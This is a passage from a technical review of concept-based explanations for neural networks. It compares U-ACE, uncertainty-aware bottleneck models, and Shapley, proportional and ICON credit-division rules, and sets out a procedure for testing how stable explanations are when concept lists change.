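In the first test on real data, Piratla and colleagues used 730 concepts to explain 50 classes of a scene network. They compared each method's ranking of the concepts with the ranking from a linear model fitted to human concept labels. U-ACE's ranks differed from this reference by an average of 9% of the list's length on ADE20K, or about 66 places, and by 11% on Pascal. Y-CBM and O-CBM differed by 16% to 20%.

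Some of this gap may come from tuning. U-ACE fits the strength of its penalty to the data, whereas the two methods compared with it used preset strengths. On one collection, O-CBM with a strong enough penalty came nearly as close to the reference as U-ACE did. A fairer test of accounting for uncertainty would compare U-ACE with a ridge regression on the same CLIP scores, tuned equally carefully but with one penalty for all concepts.

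The reference is also only an estimate of how important each concept is to the network. It is a linear model on the same 730 concepts, it has the same difficulty dividing weight among correlated ones, and its ranks shifted by 0.41 between ADE20K and Pascal. A method that stays within 0.09 of the reference on one collection and 0.11 on the other should shift by at least 0.21, yet U-ACE's reported shift is 0.19. Rounding could barely explain the discrepancy, but the averages probably cover different sets of concepts, which makes them hard to compare.

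In the second test, the researchers used 2,020 candidate words to explain a network trained on ImageNet. For 40 of its classes, earlier research had identified misleading features that often accompany the class, such as snow for dogsleds, flowers for bees and hands for potter's wheels. U-ACE ranked one of these features among its top 50 words for 36 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for the two bottleneck methods.

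All three did far better than chance. The researchers list one to eight words per class, averaging about 4.5. If any one of them counts as a success, a random ranking would succeed for only about four classes. U-ACE's lead over the better rival is less certain. Even if U-ACE succeeded in every class where that rival did and in five more, a sign test would give a 6% probability of a difference this large in either direction by luck.

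Some of the features are also easy to guess without examining the network. The list for "seashore" is seawater, ocean, water and sea, and the one for "doormat" is door. CLIP already associates such words with pictures of the class, so a method that relied mainly on CLIP could do well. The researchers didn't measure precision, meaning how many of the 50 top-ranked words the network uses. Someone looking for a hidden fault would have to investigate all 50 without knowing how many were false leads.

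Neither test changed the concept set. The evidence that U-ACE withstands such changes comes from the experiments with pasted letters and coloured images, where the researchers mostly added irrelevant words to lists that already contained the important ones.

### Hard to measure or unimportant?

A large *α* means that CLIP's scores for a concept don't match the network's embedding well, but it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the scores or the embedding. For example, a network trained to recognise melanoma might rely on the "blue-whitish veil". CLIP handles this phrase poorly, so its scores may have little to do with veils, and no direction in the embedding will match them. U-ACE then gives the concept a weight near zero, just as it would if the network didn't use veils. Dermatologists are likely to care most about such specialist concepts.

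U-ACE can also underestimate a concept's uncertainty. If CLIP's scores for "boat" actually measure water, and the network encodes water, the two match closely and U-ACE treats the concept as precisely measured. The angle can reveal CLIP's errors only when the network's embedding can't reproduce them.

For concepts that both models represent well, the errors are small and the prior has little effect. In the earlier example with "grass" and "lawn", a penalty of 0.02 on each gives "lawn" a weight of −0.43 when "grass" is on the list and +0.29 when it isn't, compared with −0.5 and +0.3 under least squares. The sign still changes. Adding "turf" also still roughly halves the weight of "grass", as it does with an ordinary L2 penalty. Noise is therefore only one source of the instability that Piratla and colleagues aimed to fix.

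An analyst can avoid some of the confusion by reporting uncertainty beside the score. *BaTCAVe* (2024), a version of TCAV for explaining the behaviour of robots, gives each importance score a standard deviation and checks how accurately the concept vector identifies its concept in held-out examples. An explanation with low accuracy is unreliable, whatever its score. If accuracy is high but the standard deviation is large, several explanations fit, often because the test examples are too similar to one another. For the melanoma network, these measures would show that the method had failed to measure the veil, so a reader would not mistake the zero score for a reliable result.

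Wenkmann and Garreau proved that adding examples makes concept vectors steadier, but *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that TCAV scores don't necessarily become steadier too. TCAV counts only signs, so when a concept has almost no effect, a tiny change in its vector can flip the sign for many pictures at once. At the second-to-last layer, the score of a truly irrelevant concept could be 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, however many examples each run used.

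### Later models that estimate uncertainty

No other group seems to have repeated the U-ACE tests. Most later work on uncertainty in bottleneck models is about whether a concept is present in a particular input, not how much the concept matters for a class.

ProbCBM, an early example from 2023, represents each concept by a spread of possible embeddings and carries the uncertainty through to the prediction. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that its uncertainty rises when something obscures the relevant part of a picture. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ProbCBM often gives low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts. The researchers calculated ProbCBM's uncertainty by multiplying many variances together and rescaling the result to between 0 and 1, which may partly explain this finding. If each of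 16 variances is 20% larger for one concept than for another, their product is about 18 times as large, so a few extreme cases can make all the others look certain after rescaling.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, use five slightly different predictors for each concept, take the lowest and highest probabilities as a range, and pass that range through a linear classifier. In the pasture example, the weights are 1.5 for grass, 2.0 for cow and 0.4 for fence, with a constant of −1.0. If the probability is between 0.8 and 0.9 for grass, between 0.3 and 0.7 for cow, and exactly 0.5 for fence, the pasture score is between 1.0 and 1.95. The weights are fixed in this calculation, so the range shows how uncertain the score is, but not whether 2.0 is the right weight for cow.

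Mukherjee and colleagues tested the model on text, including restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. In a version built on a small language model, disagreement among the predictors correlated with mistakes at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the best existing method. A separate output for ambiguity correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators were unsure, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative. However, they had trained that output to predict disagreement among annotators. This version was also slightly less accurate, at 68.2% compared with 71.1%.

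Other researchers use uncertainty at different points in the model. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable a language model's concept labels are and uses these estimates in training. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses uncertainty to decide which predicted concepts a person should correct first. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, replace the usual classifier with a typical pattern of present and absent concepts for each class. An input's distance from this pattern is both the class score and the uncertainty, so the classifier has no linear weights to compare across concept lists.

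The most relevant work on correlated concepts is *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025). The method freezes a bottleneck model already trained on concept labels and adds a small module that estimates how its uncertain concept scores vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the module adjusts the others. Suppose the scores for grass and cow each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If the user raises the grass score by 3, the expected cow score rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.64.

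On the bird collection, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4%, left concept accuracy at 94.9%, and made corrections more effective. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a full model of the same kind. But Hoffmann and colleagues used the same 112 concepts throughout and left the original classifier untouched, so its weights couldn't change. Their idea might still help U-ACE. It uses a separate error for each concept, even though CLIP probably makes many of the same mistakes for "grass" and "turf".

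*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no earlier standard measure of how stable bottleneck explanations are, and introduces one. It compares the concepts active in a clean picture with those active in a corrupted copy, such as a blurred one, and divides the number active in both by the number active in at least one. Across 15 kinds of corruption, the proposed model scored 0.3 higher on average than the baseline. The concept list stays the same throughout the test.

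*ReCBM* (2026) does vary the list, starting with no concepts and adding them one at a time to find the smallest set that keeps between 90% and 100% of the full model's performance at predicting both concepts and classes. It marks the missing concepts as unknown, and the model reconstructs values for all of them before making a prediction. The procedure can show how few concepts are needed for the predictions, but it doesn't refit the classifier to the shorter list, so the weights remain those of the full list.

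## Can credit be divided among correlated concepts in a stable way?

A group of overlapping concepts can often get a stable share of the credit, but dividing that share among its members requires choosing a convention. Statisticians have proposed several, most of which divide the *explained variance*, the part of the variation in the network's score that a linear model of the concepts reproduces. Under nearly all of these conventions, adding one concept can change how much credit the others get.

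### Four rules for one logit

Suppose the pasture logit is exactly

*y* = *a* + *b*

where *a* is the activation for grass and *b* the activation for cow, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. Together they explain all of the logit's variance. Either one alone explains 90% of it, because pictures with more grass also tend to have more cows.

The *marginal* rule credits a concept with the share of variance it explains when used by itself, so grass and cow get 0.9 each. The *partial* rule credits it with the drop in explained variance from removing it from the list, so each gets only 0.1. Either concept can explain the same 80% of the variance. The marginal rule counts that 80% twice, so its shares add up to 1.8, and the partial rule leaves it out, so its shares add up to 0.2.

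The *sequential* rule enters the concepts one at a time and credits each with what it adds. The shares now add up to 1, but whichever concept enters first gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. The *Shapley* rule, which comes from game theory, averages the sequential shares over every order and gives each concept 0.5. Statisticians have long used it for regression under the name LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains.

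Of the four, only the marginal share is certain to stay the same when the concept list changes, because it is calculated without the other concepts. However, it also gives credit to concepts the network doesn't use. If the logit were equal to *a*, cow would still get a marginal share of 0.64.

A concept's share can also stay the same while its weight changes sign. In the earlier example with grass and lawn, where the logit is *a* − 0.5*b*, all four rules happen to give grass 0.8 and lawn 0.2. Lawn's share is still 0.2 if grass is taken off the list, but its weight is negative with grass and positive without it. Shares of variance have no sign, so a reader needs the weights as well.

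### Adding a synonym

Now return to *y* = *a* + *b* and add "turf", with exactly the same activations as grass:

| Rule | Grass | Cow | Grass, with turf added | Turf | Cow, with turf added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partial | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sequential, grass first and turf last | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.367 |

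Grass and cow were tied under the Shapley rule, but adding turf, a synonym for grass, puts cow ahead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the general formulas for this case. Cow adds 0.9 when it enters first and 0.1 otherwise. With two concepts, it enters first in half the orders, so its share is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. With three, it enters first in a third of them, so its share is ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.367. Grass and turf split the remaining 0.633 equally, which gives each about 0.317.

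The synonym therefore makes grass look less important than cow when a reader compares single entries, even though it shifts credit from cow to the two names for grass combined. With ten names for grass, cow would get 0.17 and each name 0.08.

Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021), in *What makes you unique?*, found the same shift when they used Shapley values to measure how well facts about people identify them. Their example of near-duplicates is an email address and a mobile number. They also worked out what happens when a new variable identifies a person on its own, as a row number does in a database. A concept that repeats the class name could have the same effect in an explanation. If the activation for "pasture" matched the logit exactly, adding it to grass and cow would give it 0.367 of the credit and leave them 0.317 each.

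Kumar and colleagues argue that it isn't obvious whether two related features should count separately, even though the answer changes the result. They discuss a proposal to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If turf had to come after grass, turf would get no credit. Kumar and colleagues write that the other features would keep their values. But cow would enter first in only one of the three permitted orders, so with equal weight on each order it would still get 0.367. The proposal also requires one feature to cause the other, and neither of two words for the same thing causes the other.

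### Credit for concepts the network ignores

The Shapley rule also credits unused concepts. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, show that if the output depends on only one input, a second input with correlation *ρ* to it gets a Shapley share of *ρ*²/2. For a network that responds only to grass, cow therefore gets a share of 0.32. *MinShap* (2026) states more generally that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known, because it adds something in the orders where it enters early.

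Including cow in the table may be useful to someone who wants to know which concepts would help predict the network's answer, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what the network responds to.

*Proportional marginal effects* avoid this problem by weighting the orders unequally when averaging. For two concepts, the rule divides the explained variance in proportion to their partial shares. Grass and cow still get 0.5 each when the logit is *a* + *b*, but when the logit is *a* alone, grass gets all of it. Cho and Joseph give an example with three inputs and output *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.001*x*₃, where the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₃ is 0.9. Although *x*₃ barely affects the output, its Shapley share is 0.20, compared with a proportional share of 0.0000005.

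The proportional rule also handles an exact synonym well. Working through its formulas for grass, turf and cow gives shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so cow keeps its share while grass and turf split what grass had. The rule is less stable for near-synonyms. If the network uses grass and not turf, turf's share is zero however close their correlation is to 1, but a small error in measuring the activations could shift the whole share to turf. Consistent with this, *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) lists wide confidence intervals for the regression version of the rule when predictors are correlated, and narrow ones for LMG. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) favours the proportional rule because it gives a clearer ranking under high correlation, but bases this conclusion on cases with exact formulas and no sampling error.

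Cho and Joseph also prove that adding inputs leaves every proportional share unchanged if the new inputs add no information about the output to what the existing inputs provide. This is close to what an analyst with a long concept list would want, but the proof assumes that there is only one smallest set of inputs that determines the expected output. Synonyms violate this assumption, because if grass and cow are enough, so are turf and cow. A list with more concepts than the embedding has entries will usually violate it too. The result also doesn't guarantee stable shares when the list lacks a concept that the network uses.

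Shapley and proportional shares are also hard to compute, because both require a model for every subset of the list, or over a billion models for 30 concepts. Cho and Joseph's method therefore first screens out inputs that seem inactive, then divides the credit among the rest.

### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues designed their method, ICON, to find shortcuts in medical networks, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relies on plasters and pen marks. It gives any variance that concepts share to the strongest contributor. It uses images with concept labels and works on any layer:

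1. Make two tables with one row per image. One holds the layer's activations, and the other holds the concept labels and the correct answer. Standardise every column.
2. Use *partial least squares* to find a weighted sum of the columns in each table, choosing the weights so that the two sums vary together as strongly as possible.
3. Subtract from each table what its own sum accounts for, and repeat the search on the remainder. Each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same table. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the squared covariance between the tables.
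4. For each pair, order the concepts by the size of their weights. Enter them in that order into a regression that predicts the activation sum, and credit each with the variance it adds.
5. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance. The rest is the *unexplained share*.

The procedure is simpler for a single logit because there is only one pair of sums. Each concept's weight is proportional to its separate correlation with the logit, so the order of two concepts doesn't depend on what else is listed. Suppose the logit is 1.2*a* + *b* and the table omits the correct answer. Grass comes first with 0.92 and cow gets 0.08. If turf is added to the list, either grass or turf gets the 0.92, the other gets nothing, and cow stays at 0.08.

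But when the logit is *a* + *b*, grass and cow have equal weights, and sampling noise determines which gets 0.9 and which gets 0.1. The Shapley rule would give both 0.5. ICON is least stable where two concepts matter equally, and its output doesn't directly show this instability, although the weights from step 2 show which concepts overlap.

Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor can also credit the wrong concept. Suppose the logit is the sum of grass and fence, which are uncorrelated, and the network does not use a third concept, "farm", whose correlation with the logit is 0.8. Grass and fence each have a correlation of 0.71 with the logit, so farm enters first and receives credit for 64% of the logit's variance.

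Including the true label in the table has a similar effect. If the label has a correlation of 0.97 with the pasture logit, it accounts for 94% of the logit's variance, leaving 6% for grass and cow together. For an accurate network, ICON's scores therefore mostly reflect the network's accuracy. This is useful for finding shortcuts, where the analyst wants to see what explains the remaining variance, but the analyst learns little about the evidence the network uses to get the answer right.

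### How well it worked

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven other methods on the simulated images described earlier. Their error measure adds up the differences between the estimated and true shares of a layer's variance and halves the total, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. As the number of concepts grew from 5 to 100, with 500 images throughout, ICON's error at the second-to-last layer stayed near 0.20, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

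This is the best evidence so far that a method can work with a long list of concepts, but the test favoured ICON in some ways. Each irrelevant concept was correlated with at most one relevant concept, at 0.6 or less, so the strongest contributor was usually the right one to credit. Nothing in the simulation resembled "farm". Some rival methods, such as TCAV, don't estimate shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale. The researchers also scored each list separately and didn't check whether a concept kept its share from one list to the next.

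Their second test used photographs of skin lesions. They pasted the dark rim of a microscope lens into a share of the melanoma images, varied from 0% to 90%, and trained a network on each version. As the rim became more common in training, its share of the credit ICON gave to all the listed variables at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

They then tested the network that had never seen the rim on images in which the rim was increasingly correlated with melanoma, up to 0.94. ICON gave the rim less than 1% in the last two layers every time. A *linear probe*, which scores a concept by how well a linear model can read it out of the layer, gave it up to 12%. In a similar test, the researchers added a timestamp that no network had seen in training and made it coincide with the rim. ICON again stayed below 1%, while the TCAV-based score varied from 0.5% to 11% across sets of test images. These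 results are directly relevant to the earlier finding that explanations change with the probe images. Both tests assume that a network ignores a mark it has never seen, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

In these experiments, the list of nine artefacts and nine diagnoses left at least about 80% of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer of the two networks for which the researchers show this share. At the output, it left 55% unexplained for the clean network and 42% for one trained with the rim in 40% of its melanoma images. The 43% above is a share of the explained variance only.

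There was no ground truth for which concepts the brain-scan networks used, so the researchers looked for independent confirmation. One network distinguished people who binge-drink at least weekly from people who said they never do with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. By ICON's scores, the output depended mainly on the person's sex, and binge drinking itself explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also pointed to body mass index and past addiction. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result.

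The other network estimated people's age from a scan, with a typical error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in its estimates to true age, left 22% unexplained, and gave every other concept less than 1%. The probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highest after age. The researchers then tested eight concepts that ICON or the probe had ranked highly, to see whether the network's estimate still depended on each one once age and the other seven were known. It still depended only on scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, which were also ICON's top three after age. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because ICON and this test both discount what a concept shares with age.

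Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON detects only linear relationships. If a network encodes a concept nonlinearly, part of it ends up in the unexplained share, along with any concepts missing from the list. A large unexplained share is therefore a warning, but the analyst can't tell from it whether the cause is nonlinear encoding or a missing concept, or which concept is missing.

### A theorem about rankings

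Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They study prediction models, mainly collections of decision trees, that someone retrains with different random seeds. Their definitions are:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
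- It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if, for every two features, it puts one above the other.

The theorem needs one condition, called the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in a correlated group, some retrained model gives more importance to one and another model gives more to the other. Suppose one model gives grass more importance and another gives cow more. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say grass. A stable ranking would also put grass first for the second model, but a faithful one would put cow first there, so a complete ranking cannot be both. The proof was confirmed with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

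The theorem is correct, but it holds even without completeness. Faithfulness to the first model requires ranking grass above cow, and faithfulness to the second requires ranking cow above grass, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. A tie is faithful to neither model under these definitions, because it puts neither feature first. Ties avoid the contradiction only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, where a ranking must never contradict a model but may leave a pair undecided. Under that definition, the proof needs all three properties, and dropping any one of them removes the contradiction.

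Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike, each will rank higher in half the models. This argument doesn't depend on correlation, so two uncorrelated features of equal importance would swap places just as often. Correlation makes the importance scores noisier, so that unequal features swap too. In their simulations at a correlation of 0.5, features with equal effects swapped in 50% of comparisons, and features whose effects differed by 0.2 never did. At a correlation of 0.99, even features whose effects differed by 1 swapped in 48% of comparisons. The threshold in between is uncertain because, for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one table in the paper reports a swap rate of 48% and another reports 0%.

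The theorem doesn't directly apply to explaining one frozen network with different concept lists. It doesn't rule out a complete and faithful ranking for a single network, list and rule. It also takes the importance scores as given, so a ranking can be faithful to scores that are wrong.

The proof's logic carries over to concept lists, because it requires only that the two models disagree. If two lists put grass and cow in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both. For example, with the logit 1.2*a* + *b*, the Shapley shares are 0.52 for grass and 0.48 for cow. Adding turf to the list changes them to 0.33 and 0.35, which reverses the order.

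The 50% rate and the argument that such reversals are inevitable both rely on random training that treats the features symmetrically. Neither carries over here, because a person or a language model chooses the concepts. Two particular lists may well rank their shared concepts in the same order, and the analyst has to compare them to find out.

### Ties and groups

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when the average difference is small relative to its uncertainty. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, rankings from single models reversed a pair of correlated features in 18.7% of comparisons, compared with 3.7% for rankings from 25-model averages.

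Even if two features matter equally, their average scores over 25 models will differ slightly, so the analyst needs a rule for when to count them as tied. The researchers use a standard significance test, which can't prove that two features are equal and will miss many real differences when there are only a few models. Ties also don't always sort features into separate groups. For example, grass may tie with cow, and cow with fence, while grass is clearly ahead of fence.

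Averages over retrained networks describe what a training procedure tends to produce, so they don't explain one network that is already in use. An analyst could instead average that network's scores over samples of probe images to see which differences are sampling noise. The analyst could also average over concept lists, but the result would depend on which lists were included.

Another remedy is to group overlapping concepts and give each group a single share. If grass and turf count as one entry, the Shapley rule again gives 0.5 to the group and 0.5 to cow, and adding more synonyms to the group does not change these shares. The relaimpo package for the statistics language R, available from the public archive CRAN, accepts groups of predictors and can compute confidence intervals for their shares.

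Concepts should be grouped by meaning as well as correlation. Grass and turf belong together because it is unclear what it would mean for the network to use one and not the other. Grass and lawn are correlated at 0.8 in the earlier example, but the network responds to them in opposite directions. A group containing both would get a stable 100% of the variance, but readers couldn't tell from that score that the two concepts have opposite effects.

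## How should a concept set be chosen, and how can stability be tested?

Researchers have chosen concept lists to reconstruct embeddings, to keep accuracy high with few concepts, or to predict labels well. None of these goals guarantees stable weights, so the analyst has to test stability separately.

### Lists that reconstruct the embedding

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, look for concepts that can reconstruct a network's embeddings. Their method, PCBM-ReD, breaks CLIP's image embeddings into recurring patterns with a sparse autoencoder. For each pattern, a language model describes the 20 images that show it most strongly. A second model proposes ten concepts from these descriptions and rates each from 1 to 10 for relevance to the task, and the researchers keep those that score above 6. From this pool, they choose the list that minimises the total, over all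 pictures, of

‖*x* − (*β*₁*c*₁ + *β*₂*c*₂ + …)‖²

Here *x* is a picture's embedding, the *c*'s are CLIP's embeddings of the listed phrases, and the *β*'s are the best coefficients for that picture. Trying every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most. It skips any concept whose vector is an exact combination of those already chosen. Gong and colleagues describe this as keeping the concepts independent.

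This is a weak form of independence. The concept vectors that received weights of 19 and −18 in the earlier example, 0.1*u* + 0.9*v* and 0.05*u* + 0.95*v*, would both pass. Once the first is selected, adding the second reduces the error exactly as much as adding a concept that points along *u*, because either pair can reconstruct any combination of *u* and *v*. The first vector accounts for all but 0.3% of the second's squared length. The algorithm calculates this remainder for every candidate and rejects a concept only if the remainder is zero, so raising the cut-off would be an easy way to exclude such pairs.

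PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 classification tasks, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings. However, Gong and colleagues allowed at least 650 nonzero coefficients per image, and embeddings from this version of CLIP have only 768 dimensions, so that many random vectors would also preserve most of the accuracy. The results for shorter concept lists are more informative. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset nearly levelled off at 300 concepts, and the researchers call it reasonable at 50. Their selection rule beat a random choice from the same pool, most clearly when the list was short.

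In PCBM-ReD, changing the list mainly affects the activations, which are the *β*'s, because each *β* depends on the other concepts listed. A concept's weight is the inner product of its vector with a class vector, and the class vector hardly changes from list to list if every list reconstructs the embeddings well. In the toy network, the list grass, cow and fence and the list grass, barn and fence both reconstruct every embedding exactly, and with the network's own class vector, grass has a weight of 2.72 in both. But the hillside's activation for grass is 1.67 with the first list and 1.00 with the second, so the contribution of grass to the pasture score drops from 4.5 to 2.7. A stability test that compared only weights would not detect this drop.

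The rating step is a drawback when the aim is to explain an existing network. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. In the paper's example, "aquatic environment" gets 3 out of 10 for classifying birds. A bird classifier could easily rely on the water behind a bird, and the rating step would hide that reliance.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) also start from the network's own patterns, so their list is less likely to omit something the network uses. GPT-4.1 names each pattern after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. The researchers treat the name as a hypothesis, so they have a model label up to about 1,000 images for each concept and train the concept detectors on those labels. They also merge two concepts if the embeddings of their names have a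 cosine similarity above 0.98. This removes concepts with nearly identical names, but two concepts with different names can both stay on the list even if their activations are almost the same.

### The smallest list that still predicts

To find the smallest set that keeps a given share of a bottleneck's performance, *ReCBM* ranks concepts by how much they affect the prediction and how poorly the other concepts can reconstruct them. It then takes the shortest sufficient run from the top of the ranking and removes any concept that turns out to be unnecessary. These are the resulting set sizes:

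| Performance kept | Blood cells (24 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) | Simulated log-ins (12 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| 95% | 16 | 88 | 11 |
| 98% | 17 | 94 | 11 |
| 100% | 18 | 99 | 12 |

Sets for a single class are much smaller. The search found one for 166 of the 200 bird species, with 8.4 concepts on average. Given the true values of those concepts, the model identified the species with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of the species' photographs the model recognises and the share of other photographs it rejects. With 200 species, it can be high even when the model confuses several of them. For example, the set for the western gull contains only "white crown", and a rule that recognised every western gull but also mistook nine other species for it would still score about 97.7%.

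A concept's absence from a small set is poor evidence that the concept is unimportant, because the search needs only one of two synonyms and may leave out the other. A set can also include a feature because the class lacks it, such as the blue forehead among the ten concepts for the cardinal.

### Searching over many lists

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, avoid committing to one list. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a short list and repeatedly tries to replace one of its concepts:

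1. Drop a concept and split the data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, find the key phrases that best predict the label once the remaining concepts are known.
3. Show these phrases to a language model, ask it for replacement concepts, and have it mark which examples contain each one.
4. Compare the old and new lists on the second part of the data.

In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, the new list replaces the old one with probability

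min(1, *p*(held-out labels | new list) / *p*(held-out labels | old list))

The search always accepts a list that makes the held-out labels more likely. If a list makes them half as likely, the search accepts it half the time, so it can reject bad suggestions. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search concentrates on the best-predicting lists of the chosen length as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor.

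The output is a collection of lists, and the share that contain a concept indicates how firmly the data support it. In a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled lists, "complex medical history" in 59% and "hypertension" in 47%. These shares are rough, because all the published figures are consistent with as few as 17 sampled lists. "Substance dependence" appeared in only 6%, but it overlaps with drug use, and up to 82% of the lists may contain at least one of the two. In another test, where smoking was one of the true causes, the lists contained many versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues consider this desirable because the data could not distinguish between the versions. A reader should therefore look at the share of lists that contain any version of a concept.

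On 37 tasks that involved distinguishing species within a bird family, BC-LLM averaged 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a bottleneck that used human annotations. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, but BC-LLM needed only four to ten concepts per task.

Averaging over concept lists makes more sense for predictions than for weights. If half the lists included grass, lawn's weights of −0.5 with grass and +0.3 without it would average −0.1, which is not its weight in any list. Reporting both weights and how often each kind of list occurs would be clearer. BC-LLM also predicts true labels, and Feng and colleagues did not try fitting it to a network's predictions instead.

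### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with longer explanations. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each one explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or a set of example photographs. Participants with concept explanations marked which of the listed concepts were present in each of ten pictures. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four scene classes, and participants then guessed which class the network had chosen.

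| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example photographs | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the participant's markings gave the network's class the highest score. The researchers used only pictures for which correct markings would give that result, so every failure comes from marking mistakes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

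Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the network. Sixteen was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay below 32 concepts. Participants' preferences support this, but their performance shows no sharp limit at 32. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, the accuracy of the predicted answers hardly changed, and no group tried more than 32. Participants also had to mark every concept by hand, which is harder than reading a finished explanation. They had little experience with machine learning, and the researchers note that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations.

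ICON's error barely changed as the list grew to 100 concepts, and a concept left off the list can't receive any credit. This is a reason to supply every concept that has labels, even if the list is long.

These recommendations are compatible because Ramaswamy and colleagues address which concepts people read, while ICON's results concern which concepts enter the calculation. An analyst can estimate the scores with a long list and display only the 8 to 16 largest. She should not refit the model to the displayed concepts, since that would change their weights. If she fits the model with grass and lawn but displays only lawn, the table should still give lawn a weight of −0.5, with a note that the fit included grass.

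The display also needs a line for the combined contribution of the hidden concepts and another for whatever the full list leaves unexplained. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanations, displays the five concepts that contribute most to an answer and rescales their contributions to add up to one. Readers therefore can't tell whether those five concepts account for 10% of the score or 90%.

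Even for estimation, the analyst should first merge synonyms, remove concepts with unfaithful activations, and keep the list shorter than the embedding.

### A procedure for testing stability

The analyst first fixes the network, the scores to be explained, the scaling of the activations and the penalty on each weight. She can then run five tests:

1. **Resample the data with the list fixed.** Draw perhaps 50 new sets of probe pictures from the original set, with replacement, and refit the weights each time. If the method learns its concept vectors from pictures, resample those too. The variation across these fits is noise.
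2. **Remove each concept in turn.** Refit without it and compare the weights of the remaining concepts.
3. **Add irrelevant concepts.** One way is to copy an existing column of activations and shuffle it across the pictures, which removes any real connection with the network's scores. A harder test adds names of things that appear in none of the pictures, because their scores may still correlate with something in the images. Random directions are unsuitable because they carry real information about the embedding.
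4. **Swap in synonyms.** Replace "grass" with "turf", then list both. In the second case, compare the sum of their weights with the original weight of grass.
5. **Redraw the list from the same source.** Give the language model the same prompt again and compare the concepts that both lists contain. Matching synonyms by the correlation of their activations is safer than relying on their wording.

Tests 2 to 5 should use the same 50 samples as the first. The average change between two lists then measures the effect of changing the list, and the variation between samples for a single list measures the noise. In the earlier example with 100 pictures, removing grass from the list changed lawn's weight by several times the typical error, which is much too large to be noise.

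Three measures describe how well two fits agree on their shared concepts:

- *Sign agreement* is the share of concepts whose weights have the same sign in both fits. A weight of exactly zero counts as a sign of its own.
- *Top-k overlap* is the number of concepts among the *k* most important in both fits, divided by *k*.
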